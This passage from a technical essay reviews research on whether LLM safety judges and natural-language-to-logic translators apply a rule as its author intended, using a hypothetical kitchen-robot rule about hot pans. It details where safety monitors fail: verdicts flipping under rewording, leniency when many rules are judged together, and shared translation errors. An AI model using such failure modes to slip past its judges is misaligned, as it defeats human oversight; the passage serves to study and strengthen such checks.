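Suppose four people read the cook's original sentence and consider a hot pan on a cool mat. Two answer that the rule prohibits it (x = 0), one that the rule permits it (x = 1), and one that the rule does neither (x = 0.5). The average is 0.375, so d = 4 × 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.94. The undecided reader contributes 0.25 of this, and the differences between the readers contribute the rest, about 0.69. If all four had been undecided, d would have been 1 even though they all gave the same answer.

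The score depends heavily on the choice of cases. A rule about hot pans neither permits nor prohibits washing a cup, so careful readers might all answer no to both questions. DELTA would then count the rule as maximally ambiguous for that case, although a rule that doesn't cover a case isn't ambiguous in the usual sense. The method therefore needs cases to which the rule is relevant, and its scores are comparable only between rules tested on the same cases with the same raters.

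In a human study, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on free speech and applied them to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty people, split equally among Republicans, independents and Democrats, rated each policy. The researchers then replaced the people with a language model playing various stakeholders. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. That is useful for a first look at a draft rule but too weak to replace human readers. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was did worse.

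Another experiment used some policies designed to sound clear but divide readers, and others that sounded vague but did not divide them. The direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order, while the simulated raters separated the two groups perfectly. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues caution that they designed this experiment to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and that someone could probably design one to defeat their own method. Even so, rule writers should probably test their rules on concrete cases instead of relying on how clear they sound.

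### The policy-invariance test

Disagreement between readers says little about how steady each reader is. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, test this by keeping an agent's trajectory fixed and changing only the wording of the safety policy. They set out three principles:

1. If a rewrite preserves the policy's meaning, the verdict should stay the same.
2. If a rewrite makes a strict policy lenient, verdicts should change from unsafe to safe, and hardly ever the other way.
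3. Verdicts should be unstable mainly in cases where people also disagree.

The second principle catches a judge that ignores the policy. Such a judge would pass the first test perfectly.

The base policy has six criteria, which cover matters such as helping with illegal activity and sharing user data without authorisation. A language model rewrote the policy in several ways. The effect on the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" shows what each rewrite does:

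| Rewrite | What happens to the clause | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless …" | no |
| Synonyms | "is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent" | no |
| Exception first | Sharing is acceptable with verified authorisation and a violation without it. | no |
| Weaker wording | "must not" becomes "should avoid" | possibly |
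| Safe behaviour first | The clause describes proper handling before violations. | possibly |
| Irrelevant details | A version number and review date appear around the clause. | no |

Three people compared the original and rewritten policies on six points: the strength of the obligation, what the policy covers, its exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default verdict when in doubt, and how serious a risk has to be. For the first three rewrites, all three people had to agree that nothing had changed on any point. They accepted 97% of these rewrites on the first attempt, and the language model redid the rest until they passed.

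Language models sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts, even at the setting that minimises randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and measured how often two runs disagreed, which they call *jitter*. The result of interest is

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − jitter

GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts after rewrites that preserved the meaning, but its jitter was already 6.8%. Without the correction for jitter, it would have looked nearly as unstable as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and much less stable than Claude Haiku 4.5. After the correction, it had the lowest rate of changed verdicts among the four main judges.

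The trajectories came from two collections of agent logs, ASSEBench and R-Judge. In ASSEBench, each trajectory has one human label under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues count a case as clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. The results, in percent, were:

| Judge | Jitter | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception first | All three | Clear cases only | Strict to lenient |
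|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 21.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | – | 59.0 |

The columns from "Syntax" to "Clear cases only" give excess flips, and the last column gives the share of verdicts that changed when the policy became lenient. All but one of those changes went from unsafe to safe, so the judges did respond to the policy.

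On clear cases, rewrites that preserved the meaning changed between 2.7% and 21.5% of verdicts beyond jitter. The highest figure, for Gemini 3 Flash, is misleading because it counts as a flip every reply that the program could not read, and the model often returned such replies. They are a fault in the judge, but not evidence that it misread the rule. Among readable replies, the model's rate was 6.5%.

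Two other results suggest that the instability came from the judge models rather than the rule. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek were about as unstable on clear cases as on ambiguous ones, where their rates were 3.8%, 4.0% and 3.3%. Different judges also changed their verdicts on different trajectories. If unclear wording had caused the changes, they would probably have clustered in the same difficult cases.

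In one case, an agent republished health information from a public website. DeepSeek judged this safe under the original policy in all three runs, but unsafe when the exception came first. Its explanation was that the agent had shared private information without authorisation, although the information was public.

### How far to trust the clear cases

Weng and colleagues also sort all the flips by type. A flip is *explainable* if the case is ambiguous or the rewrite might change the meaning, and *unreasonable* if the case is clear and the rewrite preserves the meaning. For the four main judges, 53% to 72% of flips were explainable and 18% to 43% were unreasonable.

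The second range partly reflects the design of the test. Three of the five main rewrites preserved the meaning, and between half and three-quarters of the labelled cases were clear, so about 30% to 45% of flips would count as unreasonable even if they happened at random. The share also includes jitter. GPT-5.6-sol, a much more capable model, changed its verdict no more often after a rewrite than on identical prompts, yet 31% of its flips count as unreasonable. That share alone reduces its overall score to 0.54 out of 1, which Weng and colleagues label "fragile". The excess-flip rates are the better guide, and GPT-5.6-sol passed on that measure.

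Some of the rewrites may also have changed the rule's meaning. "Private" information is not always "confidential", and an employer can authorise a disclosure that the person concerned never consented to. Putting the exception first turns a ban on unauthorised sharing into a statement that authorised sharing is acceptable, a permission the original lacks. This rewrite caused the most flips for three of the four main judges. It does not explain all the flips on clear cases, which still make up 15% to 34% of the remaining flips when it is excluded. But a judge that reacts to the added permission may have noticed a change in meaning that the people who approved the rewrite missed.

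The clear cases, which people labelled the same way under a strict and a lenient standard, may be less clear than those labels suggest. When the policy changed from strict to lenient, the four main judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of these cases. The strict policy required the judges to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, so it may have been harsher than the human labellers' standard. If it was not, the judges were too sensitive to the policy's tone.

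A judge's steadiness also depends on the policy. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess-flip rate of the four main judges to the highest, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku's rate fell to 0.5%. An engineer would therefore have to test a judge on kitchen rules before using it for them.

### One rule at a time or all together

Agents usually follow more than one rule, and a judge may read a rule differently when it appears alongside others. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's specification. Each judge assessed every rule in a separate prompt, then the whole set in one prompt. Breaking one rule means breaking the set, so if "yes" (broken) counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, the verdict on the set should equal the highest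 verdict on any single rule.

The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. The judges were nearly always more lenient when they had the full set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when it had all the rules.

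Some of the increase comes simply from the number of rules. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of replies for each rule, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% with two rules and 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%, with 57. The verdict on the full set might still be correct. Reading rules in light of one another can be sensible, and courts do it openly. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as "be warm" and "be concise", where a strict reading of a single rule may be too harsh.

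It is more worrying when an absolute prohibition becomes negotiable. When the rule that a model must stay within its agreed scope appeared in the full set of rules, all six judges were less likely to report a violation of it. A kitchen robot's ban on putting hot pans on the plastic mat should not weaken because another rule requires it to clear the hob quickly.

When a judge gave verdicts on the individual rules and on the whole set in the same reply, the verdict on the set was almost always consistent with the individual ones. The judges could therefore combine verdicts correctly, so the conflict came from how they assessed each rule. Making them go through every rule in turn reduced conflicts for three judges but increased them for two.

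Liao and colleagues had more success with training, which lowered one judge's rate of conflict from 71% to 38%. Revising the rules without changing that judge also helped. The two best revisions, which both added explicit priorities and exemptions, made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent and only 4.0% newly inconsistent. The researchers conclude that both the judge and the rules contribute to the problem, since changing either one helped. However, consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the training used the judge's own verdicts on single rules as its target.

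### When readers agree on the wrong meaning

Competent readers can agree about a rule and still misunderstand what its author wanted. The engineers in Berry and colleagues' water-tank example all read the pump rule the same way, and that reading would have let the tank overflow. The rule-rewriting method of He and colleagues makes verdicts more consistent, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the verdicts match the rulemaker's intent. If such a method rewrote the cook's sentence as "Never put the pan on the mat while the mat is hot," readers would agree on its meaning, but the rule would still allow a hot pan to be put on the plastic mat, which would melt.

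For some rules, the shared reading is arguably what matters. People have to be able to follow a criminal law from its text, and American courts can strike one down if ordinary people would have to guess at its meaning. A hospital's rules for delivery robots may be similar, since nurses and patients plan around what they take the rules to mean. The cook's sentence, by contrast, is a private instruction meant to protect the cook's mat.

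The tests are still useful despite this objection, because disagreement among competent readers is a good reason to go back to the author. But agreement shows only that the wording leads readers to the same answer. To find out whether that answer matches the condition the author intended, someone has to ask the author about concrete cases, ideally ones where a plausible misreading would give a different verdict.

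Agreement among judge models is even weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. All five of He and colleagues' judges leaned towards broad readings when they had no instructions. A sixth judge with the same tendency would increase the apparent consensus but add little evidence about what the rule's author meant.

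## Translating the sentence into formal logic and checking the translation

A judge model may change its verdict when someone rewords a rule, or even when it gets the same prompt twice. A program that checks a trajectory against a logical formula gives the same verdict every time. It can also prove that a controller will never violate the formula, which judging cases one at a time cannot do. But a person or, more often, a language model must first translate the sentence into a formula, and the program will apply a mistranslation just as consistently.

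### Two formulas for the cook's sentence

Temporal logic builds formulas from *atomic predicates*, which are statements that are true or false at a single moment, such as "the pan is hot". It combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds operators for time:

- *Always* P means that P is true at every step.
- *Eventually* P means that P is true at one step or more.
- P *until* Q means that Q becomes true at some step and P stays true up to then.

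Linear temporal logic represents time only as a sequence of steps. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities, so it can express "within 10 seconds" or "above 60 °C".

Let "place" be true at the step where the robot sets the pan down on the mat. "Never" becomes "always not", and the two readings of "Never put the pan on the mat while it is hot" become two formulas:

- Pan reading: always not (place and pan hot)
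- Mat reading: always not (place and mat hot)

Now consider a short trajectory:

| Step | What happens | place | pan hot | mat hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot lifts the pan off the hob. | false | true | false |
| 2 | The robot sets the pan on the mat. | true | true | false |
| 3 | The robot lets go, and the mat heats up. | false | true | true |

This trajectory violates the pan formula at step 2. It satisfies the mat formula, because the mat is still cool when the pan lands on it. A trajectory that satisfies one of two formulas and violates the other is a *distinguishing trajectory*.

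A translator can also confuse an event with a state, even after the cook has explained what "it" means. "Put" describes an event, while "on" describes a state. If the translator replaces "place" with "pan on mat", which stays true as long as the pan is there, the same trajectory violates the mat formula at step 3, once the pan has heated the mat.

### Intention, sentence and formula

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) distinguishes what a person intends, what the person writes, and the resulting formula. Meaning can be lost when the person writes the sentence or when a translator turns it into a formula.

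Suppose an engineer proves that the robot's controller never violates the mat formula. Even if the proof is correct, the robot can still set a pan at 180 °C on the cool plastic mat, because the formula allows it. The proof relates the robot's behaviour only to the formula, so it cannot show that the formula matches what the cook said or planned.

Researchers have proposed several checks on the translation, and each covers a different part of the path from intention to formula.

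### Keeping more than one parse

A translator can keep several readings of an ambiguous sentence instead of choosing one. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* uses a parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence group together, and keeps up to 40 of its best-scoring analyses. Fixed templates turn each analysis into a formula. For example, "avoid A" becomes "always not A". The system then merges equivalent formulas and adds up their scores.

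For "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", this gives two formulas. One allows the robot to pass through A on its way to B, and the other requires it to stay out of A whether it goes to B or C. The method found every reading that the researchers had identified by hand for 12 test sentences, five of which had two to five readings each. When they prompted ChatGPT to list the readings of those five, it found 11 of the 14.

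One test sentence is a command for the robot to reach B and then C "while avoiding A". The reading that bans A only after the robot has reached B got 99% of the total score, and the reading that bans it throughout got 1%. These scores reflect how the parser tends to group words, so they are a weak reason to discard the stricter reading.

Keeping more parses would not help with the cook's pronoun, because both readings have the same parse. "It" has the same grammatical position whether it refers to the pan or the mat.

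### Asking before translating

A more direct approach is to find the gaps and ask the user about them. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. First, a fine-tuned language model checks for missing times, numbers and conditions, and another model asks the user to supply them. When nothing seems to be missing, a second detector checks for ambiguity, including unclear pronouns. If it finds any, the system writes several formulas for the sentence, translates them back into English, and asks the user about the point where they differ. The cook would probably get one question about how hot is too hot and another about what "it" refers to.

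On a test set of sentences with deliberate defects, the two detectors were right 91.1% and 93.1% of the time. Three computer science students with some training scored 79.3% and 72.0%, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 67.1% and 54.4%. GPT-4o created the defects by rewriting clear sentences, which may have left patterns that a trained detector could pick up. However, the detectors did about as well on defective sentences found in two existing collections.

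Ten specialists then answered the system's questions about sentences from those collections. They had not written the sentences, so they could not report what the writers had intended. When different specialists answered questions about the same sentence, the resulting formulas matched in 87.2% of pairs.

Clarifying the sentence does not protect the step after it, as Fang and colleagues' own worked example shows. After two questions, their sentence requires that if a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, another signal x₂ will "decrease 0.5" for 30 seconds, starting from the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. With F for "eventually" and G for "always", the system's final formula is

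F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The times in brackets count from the start of the trajectory, so if x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula still restricts x₂ during the first 30 seconds. It also turns a decrease *of* 0.5 into a value *below* 0.5. The translator introduced both errors after the user's answers had made the sentence clearer.

Fang and colleagues mainly score formulas by the share of symbols that match a reference formula in the same positions. ClarifySTL scored 67% and 71% on the two collections, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier system. Symbol matching is a poor measure for safety because replacing "always" with "eventually" changes only one symbol. Fang and colleagues also compared the verdicts of the generated and reference formulas on sample signals, which is more informative. The verdicts agreed 82.7% and 84.9% of the time, so they differed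 in roughly one case in six.

### Comparing formulas by the trajectories they allow

Counting matching symbols can also make a correct formula look wrong. "Always not (place and pan hot)" and "not eventually (place and pan hot)" look different but allow exactly the same trajectories. For linear temporal logic over finite trajectories, a program can test equivalence exactly by turning each formula into an *automaton*, a machine that reads a trajectory one step at a time and then accepts or rejects it. The program builds a third automaton that accepts exactly the trajectories that the first accepts and the second rejects, and a fourth with those roles swapped. If neither the third nor the fourth accepts any trajectory, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, any trajectory that one of them accepts is a distinguishing trajectory.

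Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, use it to improve translations:

1. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each write two formulas, one at a more random setting and one at a less random setting.
2. A program sends back any formula that has a syntax error or uses a predicate outside a given list.
3. For each formula, the program builds one automaton for trajectories that only this formula accepts, and another for trajectories that it rejects but some other formula accepts.
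4. It picks up to five short trajectories from each automaton.
5. A language model decides whether the sentence allows each trajectory.
6. The translators get these decisions and all four formulas, and try again until the formulas need few corrections and are close to each other.

If one translator took "it" to be the pan and another took it to be the mat, step 4 would produce something like the three-step trajectory above. The question in step 5 would then be whether the robot may set a hot pan on a cool mat. Answering that question is much easier than writing a correct formula, and the cook could answer it too.

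Saha and colleagues applied the method to 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words each. Initially, the four formulas were all equivalent for only 25.0% of the sections, compared with 86.7% of the sentences in a standard benchmark. The system eventually settled on a formula for 107 sections. One of these was true of every trajectory, so it forbade nothing. For each of the other 106, people looked at one of the shortest trajectories that violated the formula. In 89 cases (83.9%), a majority agreed that the trajectory also violated the law.

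This test can catch a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that permits something illegal. One of the formulas that Saha and colleagues present as a success has the second fault. The law requires drivers to pull over when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren and lights on, and to stay there until it has passed. The formula requires the car to *eventually* be stopped at the roadside and stay there until the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching. But "eventually" can be after the emergency vehicle has gone, so a driver who blocks it for a mile and pulls over ten minutes later satisfies the formula.

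### What the benchmarks measure

Before testing their method, Saha and colleagues removed 154 sentence-formula pairs, or 48.43% of the total, from four earlier benchmarks. Only 60 of these were ambiguous about timing. Another 76 were test questions that also appeared in the training data, and 18 had formulas that were wrong, trivial or unsuitable for finite trajectories. The researchers also reworded seven sentences in which a word such as "there" could refer to more than one place.

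The timing problem matters for safety. On a strict reading, "First turn off the hob, then move the pan" forbids moving the pan while the hob is on. On a looser reading, it only requires the robot to turn off the hob and move the pan at some later point, so the robot may also move the pan beforehand. For such sentences, the benchmarks consistently counted the looser reading as correct. Saha and colleagues argue for the strict reading, because a writer who includes the word "first" presumably means something by it.

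After they removed these sentences, their system's score rose from 87.8% to 96.4% on one benchmark and from 75.8% to 100% on another. Many of its apparent errors had therefore come from sentences whose benchmark answers were debatable. An earlier system that learned from the benchmarks' training examples improved less on the second benchmark, from 78.9% to 81.6%, probably because it had learned the looser convention.

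The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only 49 sentences, and the strict and loose readings agree on all of them. The same models scored 97.4% on those sentences when just prompted with five examples, so the automata added little. They probably help more with long, difficult texts like the driving laws, where the translators disagree more often.

### Showing the formula to the user in English

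In the methods described so far, the person who knows what the requirement is meant to say never checks the final formula. Ye and Yin's method lets the user check it without reading any logic. A model translates the requirement into a formula, and a second model, which is not given the requirement, translates the formula back into English. The user either accepts this description or explains what is wrong, in which case the process repeats, for up to ten rounds.

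In one example, the user wants a projector blind to "remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The first formula uses "eventually", so its description has the blind closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the next formula correctly uses "always".

Ye and Yin tested seven translators on 500 requirements written by experts. The results for four of them show the range:

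| Translator | Correct at first attempt | Accepted after feedback | Corrections per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 |

The smallest model could hardly use the corrections. The larger models' accuracy was 10 to 27 percentage points lower when the researchers replaced the corrections with a message saying only that the formula was wrong and the model should try again.

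In this experiment, language models stood in for the user, so the third column counts the formulas those models accepted. Experts later checked 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629 as correct. People also used the system, and with the four strongest translators they accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions. Ye and Yin do not report how many of those formulas were correct.

The method depends on an attentive reader. When the researchers made the simulated user accept faulty formulas 10% of the time, the 7-billion-parameter model appeared to succeed on 92.0% of requirements, but its true accuracy fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. A cook busy with dinner may well accept faulty formulas more often than the simulated user did.

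The description can also be wrong. In one run, the formula correctly required solar generation to be *greater than* household demand from the start, but the second model kept describing it as "not equal to" the demand, so the simulated user rejected the formula ten times. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because the user would accept a wrong formula if its description matched what they meant.

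Checking a formula in English can also fail because English is ambiguous. In a separate test of 400 cases, the automated check wrongly accepted only one formula, because of an unclear combination of "and" and "or". The cook could have the same problem. If the description of the mat formula reads "the robot never puts the pan on the mat while it is hot", the cook will recognise the original sentence and accept it. The description has to repeat the noun, as in "while the mat is hot".

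### Conformal prediction and when to withhold a formula

A system could also withhold a formula when there is reason to doubt it. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that can attach a guarantee to the output of almost any system. It uses a *calibration set* of cases with known answers, and a score for how badly an answer fits a case. The method sets a threshold so that, for example, about 90% of the correct answers in the calibration set score below it. For a new case, it returns every answer that scores below the threshold. With a small adjustment for the size of the calibration set, the returned answers include the correct one at least 90% of the time.

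The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change the probability of the whole sequence. Drawing all of them at random from the same source ensures this.

A robot needs one formula, not a set of them, so Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, use a variant that either accepts a single formula or withholds it. Their score averages two warning signs: how far the formula's back-translation differs from the sentence, and how much five repeated translations of the sentence disagree. Suppose that k of the n formulas in the calibration set are wrong but score under the threshold. The system picks the most generous threshold for which

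(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk that the user is willing to accept. With 200 calibration sentences and α = 0.1, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong formulas.

The guarantee is that, on average, at most a share α of all sentences will produce a formula that is both accepted and wrong. The share of accepted formulas that are wrong can be much higher. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 mistranslated nearly half of the sentences, and with α = 0.1 the system accepted 34.7% of its formulas. If 10% of all sentences produced wrong formulas that were accepted, the maximum the guarantee allows on average, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong (10/34.7).

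An average over sentences also does not guarantee that the cook's particular sentence is translated correctly. If its formula is wrong, the robot will apply the wrong formula every time it moves the pan. A lower limit on the risk requires more examples. Since k cannot be less than zero, α cannot be less than 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a thousand requires at least 999 sentences with known formulas.

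Exchangeability can fail when people start giving different kinds of instructions. Wang and colleagues calibrated their system on the most complex sentences, then tested it on moderately complex ones. The risk was 0.151, above the permitted 0.10. Filtering out unusual sentences made no difference in this case, although it helped in several others.

A translation counts as wrong here if it differs from a reference formula. Wang and colleagues found 114 sentences in their benchmark with conflicting reference formulas, so the same translation can count as right in one place and wrong in another. If the references follow a debatable convention, such as the looser reading of "first", the guarantee covers only agreement with that convention.

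### Compiling a policy into small tests

Some rules are hard to express in temporal logic because they depend on judgements about language. For example, a support chatbot might be required to hand over to a person once a customer has raised the same unresolved issue three times. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns such rules into programs. These programs use small language models for narrow questions, such as whether two messages raise the same issue, and ordinary code to do the counting and combine the answers.

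The system starts with a single question that contains the whole policy and runs it on human-labelled examples. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, works out which question or line of code caused each error and revises the program. It then writes new cases on which the program and the policy might disagree. A separate "teacher", also Claude Opus 4.8, labels each new case without seeing the intended answer, and the system keeps the case only if the label matches that answer. This repeats for up to eight rounds.

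Mazza and Levi tested the method on four policy tasks, using GPT-5.4-nano to answer the small questions:

| Task | GPT-5.4-nano with the whole policy | GPT-5.4-nano with the compiled program | GPT-5.5 with the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a critic of fitness advice | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Handing over to a person | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Checking an agent's plan | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
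| Finding which screen items a user means | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The scores are accuracies, except in the last row, which measures the overlap between the chosen and correct items. With the programs, a small, cheap model scored nearly as high as a much stronger one. The programs also made answers more consistent. On the last task, two open models running the program changed their answer at least once across five runs in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The compiled programs still gave the wrong verdict in about one in six cases on the first three tasks.

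A program compiled from the cook's clarified rule could read the pan's temperature from the log, compare it with 60 in code, and ask a model only whether the mat is the plastic one by the sink. If a verdict is wrong, an engineer can see which of these steps failed.

### When every translator makes the same mistake

Several of these methods treat agreement as a sign of correctness, but translators can share mistakes just as judge models can. Suppose each of four translators misreads 10% of sentences. If their errors were independent, all four would misread the same sentence only 0.01% of the time. But if half of each translator's errors came from sentences that mislead all of them in the same way, they would agree on a wrong formula for at least 5% of sentences.

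Repeated translations by a single model are the most likely to share mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 77.8% of the formulas were wrong by the benchmark's standard when GPT-5.2's repeated translations differed, so disagreement was a useful warning. Agreement offered little reassurance, because 37.5% of the formulas were still wrong when the translations agreed. Some of these errors may come from the conflicting references.

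Saha and colleagues' system has this weakness too. If all four translators produce equivalent formulas, no trajectory distinguishes them, so the system accepts the formula without anything for the judge to examine. The researchers chose this deliberately because, in their tests, the translators were right together much more often than they were wrong together. That choice is reasonable for a translation tool but riskier for a safety condition, because mistakes shared by all the translators skip the later check. The four translators also use only two different models, one of which, Kimi K2.5, serves as the judge.

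In Mazza and Levi's system, the same model writes the new cases, labels them and revises the program. If it took the cook's "it" to be the mat, the intended label and the teacher's label would match, and the training cases would push the program towards the wrong rule. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on how the teacher reads the policy. The human-labelled examples offer some protection, because the system returns the program that scores highest on them, but only if they include a case whose label differs between the two readings. A hot pan on a hot mat violates the policy under both readings, so a program with the wrong rule would still label it correctly.

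Catching a misreading that all the translators share therefore requires information from another source. Ye and Yin's method can provide it, because a cook who reads "while the mat is hot" may notice the mistake even if every model has made it.

### What the formula leaves to its predicates

Even if the cook has confirmed "always not (place and pan hot)" and every translator agrees, the threshold for "hot" is still open, and comparing formulas will not show whether two robots use the same one. If one robot counts a pan as hot from 50 °C and the other from 70 °C, they will classify a pan at 60 °C differently even though their formulas are equivalent.

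Moving the difficult part of a sentence into a predicate can also make a translation look better than it is. One section of the Virginia law defines aggressive driving through several offences, such as speeding and following too closely. Saha and colleagues' system translated it as "always not aggressive driving". The formula is hard to fault, but the program that evaluates "aggressive driving" still has to apply the whole definition. The system could use only predicates from a list that another language model had written in advance, and it often dropped distances and speed limits because the list had no predicates for them.

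*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) argues that near-perfect scores on older benchmarks are misleading because those benchmarks mostly test logical structure. The paper's benchmark also requires a system to match each phrase to a predicate that exists in the agent's world. For instance, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become a search for the object "wine_glass". The tested systems were good at the logic but much weaker at this matching.

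Even a correct match leaves practical choices to make. Ye and Yin give the example of "a blue ball", which doesn't specify which sensor a robot should use, how blue the ball must be, or how to recognise the same ball later. For "pan hot", someone has to decide whether to measure the temperature at the rim, the handle or the underside.

Signal temporal logic at least makes the temperature threshold explicit. The cook's rule becomes "always not (place and pan temperature > 60)", and anyone who reads the formula can question the 60. The logic also lets a program calculate by how much a trajectory passes or fails. If the robot sets the pan down at 58 °C, the margin is 60 − 58 = 2 degrees, and at 180 °C it is −120. A pan that passes by two degrees is safe only if the cook's limit is right and the thermometer is accurate to within two degrees.

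## Testing a judgement against the intended meaning

Someone has to compare the system's verdicts with the cook's, case by case, to find out whether 60 °C is the limit the cook wanted. This works for embeddings, judge models and formulas.

### What counts as a match

Faced with a particular case, the person who gave the constraint would call it a violation, call it safe, or leave it open. A safety judgement *matches* the intended condition if it meets two requirements:

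- It agrees with the person on every case that the person would decide.
- It gives no confident verdict on a case that the person would leave open.

Suppose the cook considers a pan at 180 °C on the plastic mat a violation and a pan at 20 °C safe, but cannot decide about the double-walled pan with boiling soup inside and a cool underside. A judge that reports a violation in all three cases raises a false alarm about the cold pan and is falsely confident about the double-walled one. A judge that always answers "unsure" is never falsely confident, but it fails the first requirement.

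The person's verdict has to be informed. A cook who doesn't know that the plastic softens at 50 °C might approve a pan at 55 °C, just as the engineers in the water-tank example approved a dangerous reading. The tester therefore has to work out which facts the person needs. The tester still has to ask the person, because, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues about software, only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

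### Three kinds of test

A *paraphrase test* rewords the constraint without changing its meaning and checks that the verdict stays the same. A *contrast test* makes a small edit to the constraint (from "never" to "always") or to the case (from a pan at 180 °C to one at 20 °C) so that the verdict should change. A *scenario test* compares the system's verdict on a concrete case with that of the person who gave the constraint.

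Paraphrase and contrast tests have a precedent in software engineering, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted to language models. They take little effort because the tester only has to know whether the verdict should stay the same or change, not what it should be. For the same reason, a judge that swapped "violation" and "safe" everywhere would pass all of them and fail only the scenario tests.

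Paraphrase and contrast tests also have to be used together. As with the policy-invariance test, a judge can pass every paraphrase test by ignoring the rule, and it can pass every contrast test by reacting to any change of wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each contrast with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. If a judge changes its verdict after 30% of contrasts and 28% of equally large paraphrases, it is probably responding to the size of the edit.

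### A test set for the cook's rule

A judge might ignore negative words such as "never" and "not", and report a violation whenever the case fits the rest of the sentence. The cook's rule is "Never put a pan hotter than 60 °C on the plastic mat by the sink." The scenario tests use this rule as written, while the other tests change its wording and always use the same case, a pan at 180 °C that the robot has just put on the plastic mat.

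| Test | Correct verdict | Imagined judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario: pan at 180 °C, plastic mat | violation | violation | pass |
| Scenario: pan at 20 °C, plastic mat | safe | safe | pass |
| Scenario: pan at 180 °C, cork mat | safe | safe | pass |
| Scenario: double-walled pan, plastic mat | open | violation | fail |
| Paraphrase: "Do not place a pan hotter than 60 °C on …" | violation | violation | pass |
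| Paraphrase: "Any pan put on the plastic mat by the sink must be at 60 °C or below." | violation | safe | fail |
| Contrast: "60 °C" becomes "200 °C" | safe | safe | pass |
| Contrast: "Never" becomes "Always" | safe | violation | fail |
| Contrast: "a pan hotter than" becomes "a pan not hotter than" | safe | violation | fail |

The judge treats every sentence as forbidding what it describes. This sentence does forbid what it describes, so the judge is right on every scenario that the cook can decide, and labelling more scenarios of the same kind would not expose the fault. The double-walled pan does not expose it either, because any judge limited to yes or no fails that test.

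The two contrasts that change a negative word reveal the judge's error, and so does the paraphrase that states the rule positively. With the paraphrase, the judge misses the violation because a pan at 180 °C doesn't fit "at 60 °C or below". The contrast that changes the number doesn't reveal the error, because the judge reads numbers correctly.

A system can also ignore negation by treating the rest of the sentence as an instruction, as OpenVLA did. Such a judge would approve of the hot pan on the plastic mat and fail the first scenario.

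### Paraphrase tests on robot trajectories

In real models too, rewordings that depart further from the original tend to expose more errors. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction from 1 to 5. They kept 2,390 recorded trajectories fixed and used 21,673 rewordings of the instructions. A model contradicted itself on a trajectory if it gave a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The share of trajectories with a contradiction was:

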